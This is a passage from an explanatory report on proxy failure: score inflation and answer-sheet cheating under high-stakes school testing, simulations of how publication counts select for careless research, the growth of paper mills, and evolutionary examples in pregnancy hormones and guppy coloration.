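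Comparisons of individual pupils show the same pattern. Among about 750 pupils who took both tests, the median maths score was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C. Other pupils took a new test with open-ended questions, designed to match the content of Test B. The researchers had first tried it in two other districts to allow for its harder format, but pupils still scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading than on Test B.

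Reading scores were less consistent. The median school's score fell eight months when Test B replaced the old test and rose only one month by 1990, so there was little gain to explain. On the old test, reading scores were four months below their 1986 level. Either the 1986 scores were inflated or pupils had learned less since then, and the data are not enough to tell which.

The differences between schools were also large. In maths, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one more than three years lower. Part of this gap comes from Test B's scale, which stretches high scores upwards. Changes in the schools' intake cannot explain the overall decline on Test C, because the proportion of minority pupils in the sample barely changed on average.

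*Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the evidence for score inflation relies heavily on this one study of an unnamed district and unnamed tests. The objection is reasonable, because nobody outside the project can check the data and the published results cover only one grade. But the study could not have been done without secrecy, and another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared being identified. Later comparisons in named places are therefore more useful for deciding whether the result was typical.

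### Kentucky and Texas against the national assessment

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils across the United States and gives no scores to individual pupils or schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare for it. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on Kentucky's state test from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP, and he called the state's gains "bogus". The slight fall could be sampling error, but if pupils had improved as much as the state test showed, NAEP scores should have risen at least somewhat. Little or none of the reported gain in that grade was therefore learning.

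RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* reports a survey which found that elementary teachers gave more time to maths or science in the grades where Kentucky tested that subject. This shift of time to tested material is a mixed route.

In Texas in the 1990s, minority pupils made large gains on the state test and much smaller ones on NAEP, according to Koretz. Some of the improvement was therefore probably real, unlike the rise in Kentucky's reading scores.

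### Chicago after 1996

Chicago attached two kinds of consequences to a test it had used for years, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. From 1996–97 the district put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached the national average in reading, and it could later dismiss or reassign the staff. Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score in reading and maths. Those who missed it went to summer school and repeated the year if they failed again. About 20 percent of third graders and 10 to 15 percent of sixth and eighth graders ended up repeating the year.

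In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (working paper 2002, journal article 2005), Jacob used pupils' backgrounds, their earlier results and the trend before 1997 to predict what they would have scored without the policy. By 2000, scores were above the prediction by about 0.30 standard deviations in maths and 0.20 in reading. Compared with other large Midwestern cities and urban districts in Illinois, the gains were 0.35 in maths and 0.25 in reading. If scores are normally distributed, a gain of 0.30 moves an average pupil from the 50th to the 62nd percentile.

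Illinois also gave pupils its own test, which played no part in Chicago's promotion or probation rules. Chicago had been catching up with other Illinois cities on this test before 1997. Afterwards it caught up no faster in third and sixth grade, but somewhat faster in eighth grade, mainly in reading. After allowing for earlier trends, Jacob estimated that the policy slightly lowered state scores. Scores fell by 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations in the highest-achieving schools, with no statistically significant change in the lowest-achieving ones. These standard deviations are for school averages, which vary less than individual scores, so a real gain should have looked larger on the state test than on the Iowa test.

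On this evidence, hardly any of the extra gain up to 1998 was learning that carried over to another test. But the state test was an imperfect check, because it had stakes of its own. The state published school results every year, and in 1995 it began using them to put weak schools on a watch list. Jacob suggests that schools may have treated the state test as the high-stakes one before 1995. If so, the earlier rise in state scores may have included coaching, and some teachers may then have shifted their attention to the Iowa test. That shift would have slowed the growth in state scores and hidden any real learning. The comparison also covers only the policy's first two years, because Illinois introduced a new test in 1999.

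Jacob then compared groups of pupils who answered identical questions on the Iowa test before and after the policy. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic maths skills, such as computation, but by only 1.7 points on complex skills. Fractions improved by 5.7 points, while word problems with several steps hardly improved. The Iowa test had more plain computation than the state test. Some pupils therefore learned maths, but only a narrow part of it, and whether the policy succeeded depends partly on how much one values basic skills such as adding fractions.

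Reading gains were spread evenly across types of question but were larger towards the end of the test, rising from 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions to 6.7 points on the last fifth. Jacob attributes this to stamina, because pupils who had once given up now kept working. He calculated that random guessing could account for at most 10 to 15 percent of the gains. Effort on the day is hard to place in the classification of routes. Working harder during the test teaches pupils nothing, but it makes the score more accurate for a pupil who used to stop halfway, because her old score understated what she knew. The increase still makes it look as if she has learned more.

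Schools also changed which pupils' scores counted. By 1998 the policy had raised the proportion of pupils in special education by one to three percentage points, and many of these pupils' scores did not count. Special education placements of weak sixth graders rose by half in the lowest-achieving schools but did not rise in the highest-achieving ones. Schools held more pupils back before they reached a grade with a promotion test. In fourth, fifth and seventh grade, the share of pupils repeating a year rose by 150 to 200 percent in 1997, from a base of little more than 1 percent. These changes cannot explain the main result, because the estimated gains stayed about the same when Jacob included pupils whose scores did not count.

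Maths and reading scores rose two to four times as much as scores in science and social studies, where the tests carried no consequences. Schools probably moved time to maths and reading, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks predicts. But scores in the other two subjects also rose, so pupils did not clearly lose anything there.

Jacob also argues that the policy was cheap. He puts its cost at $447 per pupil, compared with $3,501 a year for cutting classes from 22 pupils to 15, which raised scores by about 0.20 standard deviations in a randomised trial in Tennessee. By these figures, the Chicago policy would be better value even if only about a tenth of its gain was real, but the state test doesn't show that even that much was.

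### Altered answer sheets

Chicago's answer sheets also provide the best evidence on outright cheating. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt analysed every answer that pupils in third to seventh grade gave on the Iowa test from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classrooms where a teacher or administrator had changed answers, supplied them during the test or taught the questions beforehand.

A class that benefits from cheating should make an unusually large gain one year and an unusually small one the next, when its pupils sit the test honestly. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes by average gain on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

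*r*₁² + (1 − *r*₂)²,

where *r*₁ is the rank this year and *r*₂ is the rank of the same pupils next year. A class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.10 scores 1.71. If an excellent teacher takes her pupils to 0.95 and they make ordinary progress the next year, at 0.50, the score is only 1.15.

The other indicator is a suspicious pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical consecutive answers that was least likely to occur by chance. They also measured how closely pupils' answers agreed overall, whether the agreement was concentrated on a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right. If half of a weak class answers the five hardest questions correctly, something other than teaching is probably responsible.

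Honest classes sometimes have odd results on one indicator, so Jacob and Levitt relied on the relationship between the two. The indicators were barely related across most classrooms. If they were unrelated everywhere, one class in 400 would be in the top 5 percent on both, but more than four times as many were. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship among ordinary classes to predict how many would look highly suspicious on both indicators without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. Depending on the cut-offs, they found cheating on at least one of four tests in 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classrooms a year.

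The true share is probably higher. In simulations, the method caught fewer than 60 percent of teachers who clumsily changed six answers for half the class. It flagged only 2 percent of good teachers who achieved an equally large gain honestly. Jacob and Levitt also left out a common practice in which nearly every pupil in a class ends the test with the same letter repeated, apparently because somebody filled in the blanks.

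In spring 2002 the school district let them test the method. They selected classrooms based on that year's results, and more than 100 classrooms retook the test a few weeks later under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table shows gains since spring 2001 in points on the test's scale.

| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
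| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The average Chicago classroom gained 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths on the official test. In the classrooms most likely to have cheated, 56 percent of the reading gain and 36 percent of the maths gain disappeared on the retest. Classes that had made large gains honestly kept nearly all of them, and randomly chosen classes kept 84 percent. The retest could detect altered answers but not narrow teaching, because pupils coached for the Iowa test would also do well on a retest of the same kind. The 84 percent figure may therefore overstate how much of a typical gain was learning.

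Cheating increased with the stakes, but only in low-scoring classes. At the strictest cut-offs, 1.1 percent of classes cheated on any given test. In classes whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, the probation rule raised the likelihood of cheating by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule raised it by 0.65. Cheating did not change significantly in classes one standard deviation above average, or overall. The response is striking because the district dissolved no elementary school on probation in those years, and the promotion rule punished pupils, not teachers.

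Cheating also depended on opportunity. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat, while cheating was 65 percent less likely in classes that combined two grades, where pupils had to take two different tests. Still, Jacob estimated that additional cheating explained only a tiny part of Chicago's score gains. Most of the inflation came from things schools could do openly.

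### Real gains under No Child Left Behind

In January 2002 President Bush signed the No Child Left Behind Act, which extended similar pressure to the whole country. States had to test pupils in grades three to eight every year and judge schools by the results. If a school kept falling short, its district had to let pupils transfer and offer tutoring, and persistently weak schools could lose their staff or close.

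Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, estimated the law's effect on NAEP scores. Some states already held schools accountable for test results, so the law changed less for them. Dee and Jacob compared how scores departed from earlier trends in these states and in states where such accountability was new. By 2007 the law had raised average fourth-grade maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 59th percentile. Both weak and strong pupils improved. Eighth-grade maths improved too, particularly among traditionally low-scoring groups, but they found no sign of a gain in fourth-grade reading.

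This is the best evidence that rewarding test scores can increase learning. Teachers had no reason to coach pupils for NAEP, so the maths gain cannot simply reflect familiarity with a state's own test. The gain is nearly as large as the national rise in NAEP maths scores during the 1990s, which Jacob put at about 0.25 standard deviations. But the estimate assumes that the two groups of states would have followed similar paths after 2002 without the law, and nobody can observe whether they would have.

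The result does not show what share of the gains on state tests was real. The same NAEP rise of 0.23 standard deviations would be consistent with a state reporting a rise of 0.25, nearly all of it learning, or a rise of 0.70, two thirds of it inflated. The result also does not show what schools gave up. If they made time for maths by cutting history, NAEP maths scores would rise while students learned less history. That would count as a bypass if the goal is a good education, but not if the goal is maths.

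Maths had both the largest real gains and, in the 1991 study, the clearest inflation. Jacob notes that evaluations often find larger effects in maths, presumably because reading depends more on home and family. If schools have more control over maths scores, they can raise them more, whether through learning or inflation. A large gain in maths is therefore weak evidence of either until someone compares it with results on a second test.

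### Changing the tests

Altered answers are the easiest problem to fix. Jacob and Levitt think schools could greatly reduce them at fairly low cost with the kind of security used for college entrance exams. Narrow teaching is harder to prevent because it breaks no rule. In *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, Koretz (2005) argues that matching a test to the curriculum will not prevent score inflation. He recommends redesigning tests, setting targets that schools can reach, using several measures and giving professional judgement a role again.

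The Chicago results support the advice on targets, since cheating rose only in the classes with the most reason to fear missing them. Changing a test's content and format every year makes it harder to prepare for, but also makes scores harder to compare from year to year. Although Chicago only rotated between versions of the same test, some teachers complained that the 1997 reading test was harder than earlier ones.

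A district can also keep its main test unchanged and give a different one, with no consequences, to a sample of pupils each year. This would not stop coaching, but it would show how much of a reported gain to believe. Illinois began using its state test to judge schools in 1995, and the district would have to resist doing the same with its second test.

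## Publication counts and the selection of research methods

Chicago's schools changed what they did because they knew which test counted. Scientists face a similar measure, since hiring committees and funders often judge them by how many papers they publish. But this count can become a worse guide to good research even if no scientist tries to raise it, as long as people with long publication lists get the jobs and teach their methods to their students.

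Here the goal is true and useful findings, the proxy is the number of publications, and the regulators are the committees that hire, promote and fund researchers. The agents are laboratories and the methods they use, because a method spreads when the labs that use it do well. Competition on publication counts has grown. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures showing that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research centre, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

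### A simulation with honest laboratories

To find out whether publication pressure could spoil research without any cheating, Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 labs that always report their results honestly. The labs test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each lab has a power *W*, the probability that it gets a positive result when a hypothesis is true, and an effort *e* between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes to avoid mistakes. Its false-positive rate, the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is false, is

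α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

All labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5 percent. A lab could detect every true effect by declaring every hypothesis true, but it would then be wrong about all the false ones. More effort lets a lab keep its power high with fewer false positives. But careful work is slow, so the probability that a lab starts a study in any time step is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*, where *e* is the lab's effort.

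Journals in the model publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and each such paper earns the lab that produced it one point. At the end of each step, the program picks ten labs at random and removes the oldest. It then again picks ten at random and copies the one with the most points. The new lab inherits its parent's methods, occasionally with a small random change.

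The table applies these formulas to a lab that tests only new hypotheses for 1,000 time steps, with its power fixed at 0.8.

| Effort | Studies | False-positive rate | Papers | True findings | False findings | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 5% | 78 | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 15 | 765 | 20% | 199 | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 67% | 680 | 80 | 600 | 88% |

Smaldino and McElreath first held effort constant and let power change. Power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so every study "confirmed" its hypothesis. They call this case unrealistic because no real lab could get away with it. They then held power at 0.8, as a journal might by requiring large enough samples, and let effort change. Effort fell and the share of false findings rose, because reviewers can check a sample size much more easily than they can spot a false positive.

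### How blind copying finds the bypass route

The bypass route is to put less effort into each study. A lab that cuts its effort from 75 to 1 publishes almost nine times as many papers. Only a small part of the increase comes from saved time, which lets the lab run 1.6 times as many studies. The rest comes from false positives, which raise the share of studies with a publishable result from 12.5 to 68 percent.

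No lab has to know this for effort to fall. By the same formulas, a lab with an effort of 74 publishes about 0.6 percent more than one with an effort of 75, so it is slightly more likely to have the most points when the program chooses a lab to copy. Each simulation ran for a million steps, so many such small advantages could accumulate. Unlike rat farming, careless research is rewarded from the first small change, so variation and copying are enough to produce it.

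Whether the goal gets worse depends on how it is defined. In the table, the least careful lab makes 80 true findings and the most careful lab makes 50, so a regulator who wanted only to maximize true findings would prefer the least careful lab. But readers cannot tell which papers are true. A reader who had to check each paper before relying on it would check 8.5 papers for every true finding from the least careful lab and 1.6 for every one from the most careful lab.

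The rise in true findings also depends on the assumption that careless labs detect real effects just as often as careful ones. Smaldino and McElreath admit that keeping power and effort separate is partly a "narrative convenience". In practice, labs that put in less effort often use fewer subjects, which makes their studies more likely to miss a real effect. If power fell along with effort, the number of true findings might fall too.

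### What replication repairs

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replicating published studies did not stop labs' effort from collapsing, even under conditions that favored replication. Journals published every replication, whatever the result, and a lab gained half a point for each one. A lab whose own finding failed to replicate lost 100 points. At the start, 1 percent of labs' studies were replications, and this rate could change as labs copied one another.

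The original account of this experiment was partly wrong. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the model from its written description and confirmed its other results, but found that a coding error had made every lab replicate at the starting rate of 1 percent, whatever rate it had inherited. With the error corrected, replications rose to nearly 100 percent of studies after about 730,000 steps, then declined.

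The payoffs explain both the rise and the decline. At the starting level of effort, leaving penalties aside, a lab could expect half a point from a replication but only an eighth of a point from a new hypothesis. Journals accepted replications whatever the result, so care only slowed a replicating lab down, and the labs that spread were those that replicated quickly and badly. Once effort fell below about 4, more than half of new hypotheses gave a positive result, and testing them earned more points than replication. The false-positive rate ended at 0.67, the highest the formula allows at that power.

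Smaldino and McElreath also tried fixing the replication rate at 25 or 50 percent of all studies. This slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it. To see why, they compared careful and careless labs without any copying. With enough replication, careful labs scored higher on average because fewer of their findings failed. But some careless labs happened to avoid a failed replication and scored highest of all. Since the program copies the highest-scoring of ten labs, the average hardly matters. The result therefore depends on how far science rewards only those at the top.

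Replication also seems to become less reliable as effort falls, because labs in the model use the same methods for replications as for new research. Under the model's formulas, a replication at an effort of 75 wrongly confirms a false finding one time in 20, but at an effort of 1 it does so two times in three. Replication can serve as an audit measure only if the people who do it have no stake in the publication count and keep better standards than the labs they check.

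### Researchers who care about the goal

Nobody in Smaldino and McElreath's model is motivated to discover the truth. Oliver Braganza, who also co-authored John and colleagues' theory, added that motive in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022).

His model uses an angle to describe how far a proxy departs from the goal, much as Baker's model of bonus pay does. Suppose the angle is 45 degrees. A researcher whose methods aim only at publication turns 10 units of effort into 10 units of the proxy and about 7 of the goal. With the same effort, a colleague whose methods aim only at the goal produces 10 units of the goal and about 7 of the proxy. She needs about 14 units of effort to match the first researcher's publications, which doubles the burden on her because the burden rises with the square of effort.

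Researchers in the model choose how hard to work by weighing the satisfaction of serving the goal against the effort required and their standing in the competition. Falling below a survival threshold hurts them more than twice as much as rising above it pleases them. The level of competition is the share of researchers below the threshold. In the main runs, each researcher below it has about a 10 percent chance per step of losing their post to a newcomer, who inherits the methods of a randomly chosen winner.

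Braganza first ran the model for 100 steps with researchers who cared only about the competition. Both the proxy and the goal were highest when about 60 percent of researchers were below the threshold. Researchers made less effort when competition was weaker, and many gave up when it was stronger. Those who gave up mainly used goal-oriented methods, and some were very talented, because researchers using these methods had to work hardest to stay in the competition. Stronger competition therefore widened the gap between proxy and goal, and also replaced goal-oriented methods faster.

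He then gave everyone a moderate wish to serve the goal and ran the model for 10,000 steps. Methods again drifted towards the proxy, but stopped before they served it alone. Researchers whose methods had drifted furthest got so little satisfaction from their work that they didn't work hard enough to survive. The stopping point depended on the angle and on how much researchers cared about the goal. In this model, competition affected only how quickly methods reached that point. Once methods had settled, the best level of competition was only about 20 percent.

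In another version, researchers could choose their methods as well as their effort. Their methods then settled about twice as far from pure proxy-seeking as they did under selection alone. Researchers who care about the goal use this freedom to serve it, whereas selection alone replaces their methods regardless of what they want. Deliberate choice therefore partly protects the goal here, although it caused the trouble in Chicago's schools.

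The figures of 60 and 20 percent do not describe any real field. The existence of a best level of competition in the short run also depends on the psychology Braganza assumed. There was no such level when he made satisfaction rise linearly with proxy performance and selected winners in proportion to that performance. The limit set by researchers' motivation remained after these changes and several others. But everyone in the model always cares equally about the goal, so the model cannot show what would happen if competition gradually drove out the people who care most.

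In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, which presents an earlier version of the model, Braganza (2019) suggests that the angle approaches 90 degrees as a system becomes more complex. At 90 degrees, work aimed only at the proxy adds nothing to the goal. This is his interpretation of the model, and it can't be tested within the model.

### What the simulation assumes

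Smaldino and McElreath argue that their conclusion requires only one of two conditions, that negative results are harder to publish or that careless work is faster. This is their reply to the objection that they built the conclusion into the payoffs. The numbers in the table support their reply. The least careful lab would still publish 1.6 times as much as the most careful if journals published negative results as readily as positive ones, and 5.4 times as much if care took no time. Carelessness would bring no advantage only if neither condition held. Smaldino and McElreath did not test the model across its full range of settings, but they published the code so that others could.

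The assumption that publication points alone decide whose methods spread is harder to defend. Smaldino and McElreath accept that committees also consider the quality of the work, the importance of the topic and the opinion of colleagues, and that in some fields this may be enough to maintain standards. Their simulation therefore shows what happens where the publication count dominates, and the extent to which it does so in a given field still has to be determined.

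Their historical evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, despite methodologists' complaints about low power since 1962. But the model predicts a decline from good methods to bad ones, whereas the methods in these studies were poor throughout. The comparison is also loose because power in the model covers everything a lab does to get a positive result, including flexible analysis, so it can be high even when samples are small.

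Publication counts still carry some information. In Braganza's model, more talented researchers score higher on the proxy, so selecting on it keeps talent in the system but also spreads proxy-oriented methods. A long list of papers may therefore belong to an excellent scientist or a careless one. Reading the papers would help a committee tell which, but Smaldino and McElreath point out that committees rely on counts partly because they don't have time to read.

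### Selection, incentives and fraud

A researcher's list of papers can grow at the expense of good science in three ways, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | What happens | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Labs with quick methods win more posts and train more students | Hiring and funding that depend less on the count |
| Response to incentives | Researchers change their own methods to publish more | The same, or rules that make the quick method unpublishable |
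| Fraud | Researchers invent results or buy papers | Detection and penalties |

Eisner (2018), in *Reproducibility of science*, describes a model of the ordinary response to incentives. In this model, scientists who want the best careers should mostly look for new results in small studies with 10 to 40 percent power, and half of what they publish will then be wrong. Smaldino and McElreath's labs end up in much the same position without calculating the best strategy, so either process could produce a field full of weak studies.

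Researchers could try to separate the effects of incentives and selection by following individual careers. If incentives are responsible, established scientists should change their methods soon after a university starts counting papers, whereas under selection they should keep their methods while newcomers arrive with worse ones. Smaldino and McElreath also note that common misunderstandings of statistics tend to make positive results more likely, while misunderstandings that would hurt a career are much rarer. Selection would produce this pattern even among researchers who make these mistakes honestly, but wishful thinking might too.

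Better training could help if the problem were that scientists misunderstood statistics, but it does little against selection, because scientists who ignore the training publish more. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019), Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens favour more open research practices and awarding some funding partly by lottery. A lottery weakens the link between publication count and survival, which is the feedback that drives the selection.

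The line between gaming and fraud is less clear than the table suggests. *Quantitative research assessment* separates gaming with real papers, even poor ones, from selling fabricated papers. Eisner began with a similar distinction between fraud and poor research but later doubted its usefulness, because a scientist who knowingly keeps using unreliable methods accepts that more of the results will mislead people.

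### Paper mills

Paper mills are businesses that write fake or very poor papers in bulk and sell places on the author list. They have no interest in the findings and need no academic careers themselves, but they make money because other people's careers depend on the proxy. They sell those people a route around the goal that few of them could have built alone. Their prices follow the proxy closely. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account, reports that first and last place on the author list cost the most and that the price rises once a journal has accepted the paper.

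Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, studied how these businesses get papers into journals. They began with *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each paper, and looked for editors who had accepted far more papers that were later retracted or criticised than chance would explain. They also looked for authors whose papers went to those editors unusually often. This identified 45 of the journal's editors, or one in 400. These editors handled 1.3 percent of the journal's papers but 30 percent of its retracted ones, and 25 of them had also written papers that the journal retracted.

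Richardson and colleagues also used duplicated images as evidence, linking 2,213 papers that shared them. The linked papers tended to come out at around the same time and with the same publishers, as one would expect if a business were placing them in batches. Only 34 percent had been retracted, although when the same image appears in two supposedly separate experiments, at least one of them did not happen as described.

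They also compared how fast different parts of the literature are growing. The last column is simple arithmetic from the doubling times.

| Papers | Doubling time | Growth over six years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All scientific papers | 15 years | 1.3 times |
| Papers criticised on PubPeer, a review website | 3.6 years | 3.2 times |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 3.5 times |
| Suspected paper-mill products | 1.5 years | 16 times |

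The bottom three rows include only cases that somebody has detected. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that changes in detection could create false trends, and that large-scale fraud may have existed long before anyone looked for it. A comparison between fields makes it less likely that greater scrutiny alone explains the retractions. In six areas of RNA biology, journals corrected a similar share of papers, between 1.5 and 2.5 percent, but retraction rates ranged from about 0.1 percent for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to a peak of around 4 percent for some areas of cancer research. If closer reading alone had produced the retractions, correction rates should have varied more too.

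Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) avoided part of the detection problem by applying one test to papers from every year. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, they trained a language model to recognise titles and abstracts that resemble those of retracted paper-mill products. The model flagged 9.9 percent of 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. The share rose from about 1 percent a year in the early 2000s to more than 15 percent in the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, the share passed 10 percent in 2022.

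Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent of the model's flags could be mistaken. Correcting the total for the error rates in their two validation tests gives a true share of roughly 7 to 10 percent. The model was trained mainly on papers published since 2013, so it may miss older fakes and overstate the growth in their number. Estimates for biomedicine as a whole are lower. Scancar and colleagues cite one of 3 percent, and *Fake publications in biomedical science* estimates 5.8 percent for 2023, or about 107,800 papers, 19 times the number of retractions that year.

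Buying papers may be close to normal where the pressure to publish is strongest. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents at hospitals in southwest China in which 47 percent admitted to buying or selling papers, writing papers for others or having others write theirs. For a young doctor in such a hospital, an ordinary response to incentives becomes hard to distinguish from fraud. Journals and universities may also have less reason to check papers closely, since the same papers and citations can raise a journal's impact factor and a university's ranking.

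Paper mills adapt when databases drop the journals they use. Many institutions use the Scopus database to decide which papers count, and its operators can drop a journal they no longer trust. Richardson and colleagues tracked the website of the Academic Research and Development Association, a business that listed journals where it could guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus later dropped a third of the journals it indexed from the 2020 list, compared with 0.5 percent of all its journals. In May 2021 the business removed a group of journals that Scopus had dropped and soon replaced them with new ones.

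The number of flagged cancer papers fell slightly after 2022, but Scancar and colleagues cannot tell whether publishers had become better at stopping paper mills or the mills had switched to new templates written with AI. Delays in listing recent papers may also explain some of the fall. Three journals now use the model to screen submissions, with people making the final decision. The journals don't tell authors when the model flags a paper, because mills could then learn which phrases to avoid.

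## Pregnancy hormones and red plumage

Selection can find bypass routes without any planning by the embryo, as it did without planning among the simulated laboratories, because embryos that do well on the tests set by their mother's body survive to leave descendants. Dakota McCoy, who also co-wrote John and colleagues' theory, has studied two possible cases with David Haig, another evolutionary biologist: a hormone that embryos use to keep a pregnancy going, and the red colour of male birds. Researchers can measure both signals precisely, but the history of each is mostly inferred, as is the claim that it has become a worse guide to quality.

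### How an embryo keeps a pregnancy going

McCoy and Haig (2020), in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*, compare early pregnancy to a high-stakes exam. Raising a child takes a lot of a mother's resources, so losing a weak embryo early leaves her more for a healthier one later. The embryo's interest is different because it has only one chance to live. McCoy and Haig cite estimates that at least 22 percent of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70 percent, die in the first month after conception. Some presumably die without being tested, so these figures are an upper limit on the share that the mother's body rejects. In this report's terms, her body is the regulator, the embryo is the agent, the proxy is the level of a hormone in her blood, and the goal is healthy offspring.

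The test works through a temporary gland called the corpus luteum, which forms in the ovary after it releases an egg.

- The corpus luteum makes progesterone, which maintains the lining of the uterus.
- It does so only while luteinizing hormone (LH), from the mother's pituitary gland, stimulates it.
- The amount of LH it needs rises quickly. About two weeks after ovulation her own supply is too low, progesterone falls and she sheds the lining, along with any embryo in it.
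- An embryo can prevent this by releasing chorionic gonadotropin (CG), which acts on the same receptor as LH.

By the seventh week the placenta makes enough progesterone by itself, and the pregnancy no longer depends on the corpus luteum.

McCoy and Haig think this arrangement began with a conflict between mother and embryo. At first, a mother could end a pregnancy by reducing her own LH. An embryo that made a similar hormone could survive the reduction, whatever its condition. Mothers then evolved a corpus luteum that needed much more hormone, which made CG a useful test of an embryo's health. CG is a complex protein with sugars attached, so an embryo with serious defects would struggle to make much of it. Embryos then evolved two ways to raise CG levels without being healthier.

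One way to raise the level of CG is to carry more copies of the gene for its distinctive part. Humans have six copies in each set of chromosomes and rhesus macaques have three. The other way is to make the molecule last longer. Human CG lasts longer than LH because it has an extra tail that LH lacks. Estimates of its half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of it, run from 11 to 462 hours, compared with 21 to 25 minutes for LH.

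By lengthening the hormone's half-life, the tail could greatly raise its level in the blood. If an embryo makes a hormone at a constant rate *P* and the half-life is *h*, the amount in the blood settles at *P* × *h* / ln 2. Raising *h* from 25 minutes to 11 hours multiplies that amount by 26, while six equally active gene copies would multiply it by only six. A half-life of 462 hours would in theory multiply it by about 1,100, but the hormone would take 19 days to reach half that level, and the embryo has less than two weeks before menstruation.

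The table separates the evidence from the proposed history.

| Proposed step | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Embryos make their own version of LH | Simian primates and the horse family evolved CG independently | The first CG saved embryos that mothers would otherwise have lost |
| Mothers require more hormone | The requirement rises steeply in species with CG, but not in other mammals | It rose in response to CG |
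| Embryos produce more | Primates have extra copies of the gene | The copies spread because they helped embryos pass, whatever their health |
| CG lasts longer | Human CG lasts at least 26 times as long as LH, and horses clear LH 5.7 times as fast as CG | The longer half-life spread for the same reason |

Horses provide the strongest support for this history. They evolved CG separately, yet their CG also has a tail that makes it last longer, which would be unlikely if nothing favoured a higher level. But the order of events is uncertain. The mother's requirement might have risen first, for some other reason, and CG might have evolved because it suited both mother and embryo. McCoy and Haig call the first step a conjecture. They also predict that the mother's receptors should have evolved unusually fast at the sites where such hormones bind, and this prediction could help test the conjecture.

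John and colleagues differ slightly from McCoy and Haig in treating LH as the mother's original proxy for a viable embryo. McCoy and Haig's version makes more sense, because LH came from the mother's own pituitary gland and so could not have carried much information about the embryo. Nobody knows what test, if any, she used before CG.

Even if the whole history is right, it shows escalation more clearly than proxy failure. Every human embryo now has the extra gene copies and the long-lasting hormone, so differences in CG between embryos may still reflect their health. To show that the proxy has failed, researchers would need a record of CG predicting an embryo's quality less well now than it once did, and no such record exists.

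### Substitute pigments in guppies

Many birds and fish get their red, orange and yellow colours from carotenoids, pigments that animals cannot make and have to eat. A brightly coloured male has presumably found plenty of food and may have few parasites, and females often prefer such males. Toomey and McGraw (2012), in *Mate choice for a male carotenoid-based ornament*, altered the colour of male house finches and found that females preferred to associate with the red ones. Because the researchers had chosen the colours, the females were responding to redness itself rather than to some other feature of healthy males. The females are the regulators, the males are the agents, redness is the proxy and the goal is a healthy mate.

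The orange spots of male guppies contain carotenoids from food and drosopterins, red pigments that the fish make themselves. Making their own pigment seems to give males an easy way to fake the signal. John and colleagues cite this as a case of gaming, based on *Carotenoid scarcity, synthetic pteridine pigments and the evolution of sexual coloration* (Grether, Hudon and Endler, 2001), but the guppy research supports a weaker conclusion.

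Male guppies make more drosopterin where carotenoids are more plentiful, the opposite of what they would do if they used it to hide a poor diet. Grether, Cummings and Hudon (2005), in *Countergradient variation in the sexual coloration of guppies*, found that the two pigments rise and fall together across streams in Trinidad, so their ratio stays roughly the same. Suppose males have 10 units of carotenoid in one stream and 6 in another. If they always add half that amount of drosopterin, the totals are 15 and 9, and the difference in diet is still obvious. If they were compensating for diet, they would add 5 units in the first stream and 9 in the second, which would bring both totals to 15.

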